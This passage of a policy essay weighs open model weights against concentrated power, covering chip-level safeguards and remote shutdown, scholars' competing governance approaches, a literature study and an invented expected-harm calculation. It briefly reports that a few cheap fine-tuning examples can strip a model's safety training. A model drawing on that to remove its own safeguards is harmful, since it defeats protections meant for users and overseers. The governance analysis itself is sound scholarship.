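- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models run only on registered installations, so that nobody can copy them secretly.
- Chips check in at intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people could no longer run the strongest models wherever they liked. The first would miss small but dangerous modifications, as the laws' computing thresholds do. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo a model's safety training. The experiment also worked through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness.

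FlexHEG is still a proposal, though some of its components already exist. Many server processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects data and can prove which program is running there. Researchers have run small DeepSeek models inside one. But most of these environments are on general-purpose processors, and in the same tests graphics chips were about 12 times faster on average. Even if Nvidia adopted FlexHEG tomorrow, older chips would keep working without it for years, and smugglers would have a new reason to trade in them. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

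A chip that reports on its user, or that someone can disable remotely, is also a tool for surveillance and control. Gomes acknowledges that governments could use such chips to watch legitimate research, hurt a favoured company's competitors or shut down computing they found inconvenient. Even an ally might refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. If a hospital downloaded a model so that no foreign government could interrupt its work, running it on these chips would make such interruption possible again.

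To prevent this, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to sign any shutdown command, as with the locks on American nuclear weapons, so that no single government or company could trigger one. Independent auditors would inspect a permanent record of every order, the rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups could challenge decisions before an independent body. An international agency, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. These precautions are sensible, but rival governments would have to agree on who can sign. Logging large training runs is much less dangerous than remote shutdown, and countries could try logging alone.

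### An appeal for people who are refused

Most of these designs give rights to developers or researchers. They do little for a small security firm that is refused access to a company's strongest model. Europe's Digital Services Act again offers a precedent. If a social network removes a user's post, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body's decision does not bind the network.

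A small panel of security experts could review refused applications for vetted access, though deciding whether a stranger should have hacking tools is harder than deciding whether a post should have been deleted. The panel's published decisions would show whether a company was favouring its largest customers. Running the panel would cost very little compared with training a model.

| Design, and what exists | Who decides | Who pays | Who can appeal | Effect on concentration | Effect on accountability | Main objection |
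|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private assessors (proposed) | Assessors, under government rules | Developers | Developers, against an order to stop | Small; may burden newcomers | Stronger if assessors are independent | Assessors depend on their clients |
| Government assessors (voluntary tests exist) | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Developers, if the law provides for it | Moves power to the state | Stronger if the agency has enough staff | The state may abuse its power |
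| Guaranteed research access (law for online platforms; voluntary for AI) | A regulator | Research funders | Companies can ask for changes | Spreads knowledge more than control | Exposes problems but cannot force repairs | More chances for leaks |
| Research commons (small pilots) | Unsettled | Governments, companies and donors | Unsettled | Adds a centre of expertise | Gives officials neutral advice | Cannot match the labs' budgets |
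| Publicly owned AI (smaller models exist) | A public body | Taxpayers | Citizens, through courts and elections | Adds a non-commercial developer | Answers to voters | Cost, and state control |
| Staged release (voluntary examples) | Safety institutes, if adopted; developers now | Mostly developers | Unsettled | Spreads use, but later | Stronger before release | One leak ends the restriction |
| Safe harbours (proposed) | Legislators and evaluators | Victims, if the shield covers their claims | Developers and victims, in court | Encourages open releases | Weaker if the conditions are lax | Reduces the reason for caution |
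| Safeguards in chips (components exist) | A group of governments | Chip makers and buyers | Civil society groups, before an independent body | Leaves chip supply concentrated | Creates a record of large training runs | Surveillance and remote shutdown |

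## How do governance scholars weigh concentration against accountability?

People's preferences among these designs depend partly on what they fear. Someone who worries most about an engineered pandemic will care more about keeping dangerous models off the internet than about who owns them, while someone who worries about a few companies running the economy may see that restriction as part of the problem. AI governance scholars have developed at least four answers, some of which overlap.

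### Restrict the most dangerous capabilities

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should not publish some highly capable models, at least initially. They agreed that open-source software has generally helped defenders more than attackers, but expected the opposite for powerful AI. Attackers who hold the weights can train new abilities into the model and study it for weaknesses, while defenders need slow, expensive research to find its flaws and often can't easily fix them.

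The most attractive part of the argument is that restricting access to a model need not mean giving up the benefits of openness. The paper suggests safer ways to pursue outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. Researchers and auditors could get special access to a closed model, developers could release it in stages, and the public could have a say in how companies govern it. Developers could still publish the weights once society was better prepared.

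In practice, restrictions have tended to arrive before their substitutes, as when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises both Anthropic and the government, arguing that limiting access to Mythos concentrated control in a few companies, while Washington and the industry underfunded the policies that would help societies resist cyberattacks in the long run.

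Later work by members of this group gives such concerns more weight. Elizabeth Seger said in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Markus Anderljung, one of her co-authors in 2023, co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. Özcan and colleagues, who favour a similar approach, want risk assessments, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, to determine how open each model should be. All of them still allow for restriction, but more as a way to gain time than as a permanent solution.

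### Prepare society for capable models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would give restriction a much smaller role. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

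A year later they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has already occurred.
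- It burdens people other than those who cause the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws, for example through an emergency declaration.

By this test, the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was extraordinary on all three counts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such measures need a much stronger justification, not that they are always wrong. They think testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time, and that export controls on chips are a modest measure.

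Some governance scholars doubt that stricter controls on AI would work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and still required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

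Resilience works no matter who built the attacker's model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. By contrast, a policy that relies on keeping models scarce could fail suddenly if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train them.

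The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because the strongest models of 2026 can build a whole attack themselves, whereas a fuzzer finds a flaw and leaves a person to plan and carry out the attack. Resilience also depends on governments doing many routine tasks well, such as funding hospitals' defences and coordinating agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has a poor record at this, and suggest that extraordinary measures tempt politicians because the president can order them unilaterally.

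In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion from a more worried starting point. She accepts that AI misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks a serious attempt to keep models capable of such harm out of most people's hands would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom. She proposes that defenders use what she calls an adaptation buffer to prepare for a capability before it becomes cheap and common. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, which introduces a podcast interview with her, describes this buffer as the window for adapting after someone first demonstrates the capability, usually at high cost.

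By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were describing AI in stronger terms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience to become central. Their case therefore depends less on slow progress, although faster progress would leave less time to build defences.

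Critics doubt that resilience is enough for the worst cases. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that society can't keep up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if someone accepts there are realistic scenarios in which humanity can survive only by holding AI back, but refuses to consider restraint, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". It recommends at least developing the ability to slow down. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another forum reply, calls the view of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong" but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

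### Treat corporate power as the main problem

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, focuses on the companies. Its co-director Sarah Myers West helped write the 2024 argument that open models don't change who holds power over chips, data and computing. AI Now therefore can't simply recommend wider use of open models as a way to decentralise power.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Myers West and Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, argue that the rush to adopt military AI lets technologists, rather than governments and legislatures, make life-or-death decisions, often with little transparency or accountability. This may also affect civilians, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other. If the armed forces accept weaker evidence that a system is safe, a hospital's supplier may eventually ask for the same treatment.

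In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu, AI Now co-founder Kate Crawford and colleagues argue that AI developers' dominant goal, building autonomous systems that outperform people, tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite". They would rather developers build AI that helps people create and cooperate.

AI Now argues that deciding how much danger the public should accept is a political choice. Anthropic makes that choice when it withholds a model, as does Moonshot when it publishes one. In 2023, AI Now and two other groups proposed requiring companies to prove, at each stage of a system's life, that it is not harmful. In *The Problem With Public Private Partnerships in AI*, Kak and Myers West make a related demand that companies first do a better job of demonstrating AI's benefits to society.

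Reducing corporate power does not by itself stop an attacker. Ten smaller labs could each publish a dangerous model, and stronger competition might make all of them less cautious. Requiring proof of safety would address this, but the rule would be very strict for open weights, since no developer can test every change that someone might make. Applied literally, it could leave the strongest models with the few companies that can afford to produce the proof.

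Some critics of corporate power also underestimate the technology. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has largely mocked or ignored AI instead of engaging with it. This criticism covers a whole movement, so it may be unfair to particular researchers. Someone who thinks that models can't do much will worry less about misuse. But the case against unaccountable companies doesn't depend on thinking that models are weak, and is stronger if their products are powerful.

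### Divide authority so that nobody can dominate

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, take their model from James Madison, who helped design the American constitution so that each part of government could restrain the others. They apply this idea to what they call four societal actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems. They include AI systems because people and institutions have to respond to these systems' decisions, for example when a bank freezes an account that its fraud software has flagged. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve rights.

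Their framework lists ways in which each can check the others. These are some of the examples:

| Who acts | Checks on the state | Checks on companies | Checks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Voting and protest | Strikes, lawsuits and buying elsewhere | Refusing to use them |
| The state | | Regulation, competition law and taxes | Bans, export controls and shutdown mechanisms |
| Companies | Lobbying and ownership of infrastructure that the state needs | | Limits on capabilities and control of training data |

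Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would centralise some powers and spread out others. A central oversight body could demand documents from companies, and the law could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Communities could refuse to have an AI system deployed locally. Open, public and private models would compete, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it.

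Some governance scholars would judge AI governance by stability and by "aspiration", their term for people's freedom and opportunity. A country with a single licensed AI company might be orderly but offer little freedom or opportunity. A country where anyone could release any AI system might have plenty of new ideas but collapse after a serious attack. The aim is to do well on both measures and to keep adjusting as AI changes.

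This approach appeals to people who don't want to rely on the good character of any company or government. In the Fable 5 case, a time limit and an independent review might have restrained the commerce secretary without leaving the final decision to Anthropic. The weakness of this approach is that it can be slow. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

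Checks and balances also work best when someone can revisit a decision, and no one can undo the publication of a model's weights. Once the weights are public, a town could stop its police from using the model but couldn't stop residents from downloading it. Someone needs to make the final decision before release, and dividing authority doesn't settle who should make it. Calling AI systems actors might also help companies blame the systems for mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't resolve who is accountable for harm, and leave this to future work.

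### A study of 3,555 papers

Much of this scholarship comes from two fields. AI safety researchers study how powerful systems might fail or help attackers, while AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and the harm existing systems do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how much the two fields engage with each other. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, which develops closed models.

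The researchers collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper whose full text was available and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high.

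| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

About 95% of the papers therefore count as disengaged. That label is often unfair because it suggests a refusal to talk, and a paper on bias in hiring software may have no reason to mention superintelligence. Among the rest, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that talk of future catastrophes obscures present harm.

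Another AI model sorted the arguments in the 163 remaining papers into 15 themes. Only openness differed significantly in frequency between the three smaller groups. Many coexistence and bridging papers discussed it in terms of misuse and staged release. Some bridging papers also discussed who controls AI and who can afford it. In one that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, Kapoor and two co-authors argue that open weights are probably essential protection against a company changing its strategy. In another, Varshney warns that open access may be "colonial" if using it costs too much.

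Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the debate over openness contains the central disagreement about how much centralised control is justified. They want researchers to study misuse together with power and access, and say that technical answers are still missing. Some technical answers would help, such as a way to publish model weights that resist harmful retraining, but they would not settle how much a government should trust Anthropic.

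The evidence about openness is fairly thin. The two researchers checked GPT-6 Luna's scores on 272 papers, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures do not measure independent agreement. They did not check the analysis of themes in this way. The finding also describes what academics write about, which may differ from what persuades politicians.

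### What drives the disagreement

People who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power each think the harm they fear is harder to undo. Developers can't take back model weights once they are published, which is why Seger and colleagues would rather wait. Expansions of government power have sometimes been reversed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for itself and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance, which the public accepted. If AI helped a leader seize power, as Forethought's work on coups describes, the result might last as long as the effects of leaked weights.

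The balance between attack and defence also matters, and it is worse for defenders in biology than in software. Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about which of these fields to generalise from.

Researchers can at least measure how long a restriction delays the spread of a capability. In July 2026, Britain's AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that keeping models scarce delays the spread by months rather than years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma argues that in the long run, controlling the models matters less than controlling the other things attackers need to cause harm with them. In biology, these might include equipment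 and materials.

Trust in government is hard to measure, and governance scholars disagree about how much is warranted. Seger and colleagues would let governments enforce safety measures on open models when the stakes are high enough. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep growing, though their own plan needs competent public agencies. AI Now is wary of governments that rely on the companies they are supposed to control. These judgements come partly from political experience, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about them.

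### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a company has trained a model with dangerous abilities, and a government is deciding whether to stop it from publishing the weights. If the only aim is to minimise expected harm, restriction is better when

*m* × *M* > *a* × *A*.

Here *m* is how much restriction lowers the probability of a misuse catastrophe, and *M* is the harm such a catastrophe would do. The variable *a* is how much restriction raises the probability of a serious abuse of power, and *A* is the harm such an abuse would do.

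The numbers in this example are invented. Over five years, restricting the model lowers the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of an abuse of power by 0.5 points. The catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and the abuse of power 200. Restriction therefore avoids 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm and adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 unit, so the government should restrict the model.

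Now suppose a rival publishes a similar model after six months. Attackers can use that one instead, so restriction prevents misuse for only 6 of the 60 months. If the risk is the same every month, restriction avoids 0.2 units of harm.

The risk of abuse may not shrink as much. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points comes from one group having exclusive use of the model, which ends when the rival's version appears. The other 0.4 points come from powers the government created to enforce the restriction, such as an office that can block any release, which remain after the rival's version appears. The added harm is then 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82 units, about four times the harm avoided, so publishing becomes the better choice.

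| Invented case | Misuse harm avoided | Abuse-of-power harm added | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival publishes a similar model for five years | 2 | 1 | Restrict |
| A rival publishes one after six months | 0.2 | 0.82 | Publish |
| A rival publishes after six months, but defenders have halved the remaining risk by then | 1.1 | 0.82 | Restrict |
| A rival publishes after six months, and the enforcement powers expire on the same day | 0.2 | 0.1 | Restrict |

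With these numbers and no preparation by defenders, a restriction whose enforcement powers never expire is worthwhile only if rivals need more than about 27 months to catch up, far longer than the lag AISI measured. But if defenders use the six months well, as Toner recommends, the restriction can still be worthwhile, provided they reduce the later risk by at least a little over a third. A time limit on the new powers, like those in *The Digital Gorilla*, has a similar effect because it removes most of the added danger.

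The formula would give different results under different assumptions, and nobody has good estimates to put into it. The 272 experts in the Delphi survey judged weapons and cyberattacks about as likely to cause a catastrophe as power centralisation, but they were not asked how much a particular restriction would change each probability, which the formula requires.

### What the formula leaves out

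The comparison counts only disasters and ignores the benefits of publication, such as a clinic running the model on its own computers or students learning from it. Including those benefits would favour publication, especially for models whose dangers are small or speculative. But if *M* includes a harm as large as human extinction, even a tiny reduction in its probability can outweigh everything else, and the answer then depends on a number that somebody has more or less guessed.

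Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that governments have historically expanded their powers during crises, so a catastrophic attack with an open model might produce the concentration of power that its publisher hoped to avoid. Keeping a model closed doesn't remove the risk of misuse either, since thieves can steal the weights and the company's staff can abuse them.

A good result on average can still be unfair to some people. A company that restricts a model might earn more from it while a hospital abroad loses a tool it needed. If the company publishes the model instead, researchers gain a great deal while other people suffer any attack it enables. The formula adds up these gains and losses but does not account for whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it.

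Legitimacy matters even when a decision is correct. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to award grades. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and because it was opaque, officials could not defend its decisions in the normal way. After a public outcry, the government went back to teachers' assessments. A more accurate algorithm would have caused fewer complaints, but students would still have wanted reasons and a way to appeal. People turned away by an AI company have much the same interest in an explanation, even if the company's policy makes the world safer.

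Rights limit what a government or company may do to someone to produce a better overall outcome. A programmer's right to publish code does not disappear whenever secrecy would be slightly better on balance, although most legal systems allow restrictions for serious enough reasons. Similarly, a developer cannot justify exposing strangers to unlimited risk just because its model helps more people than it hurts.
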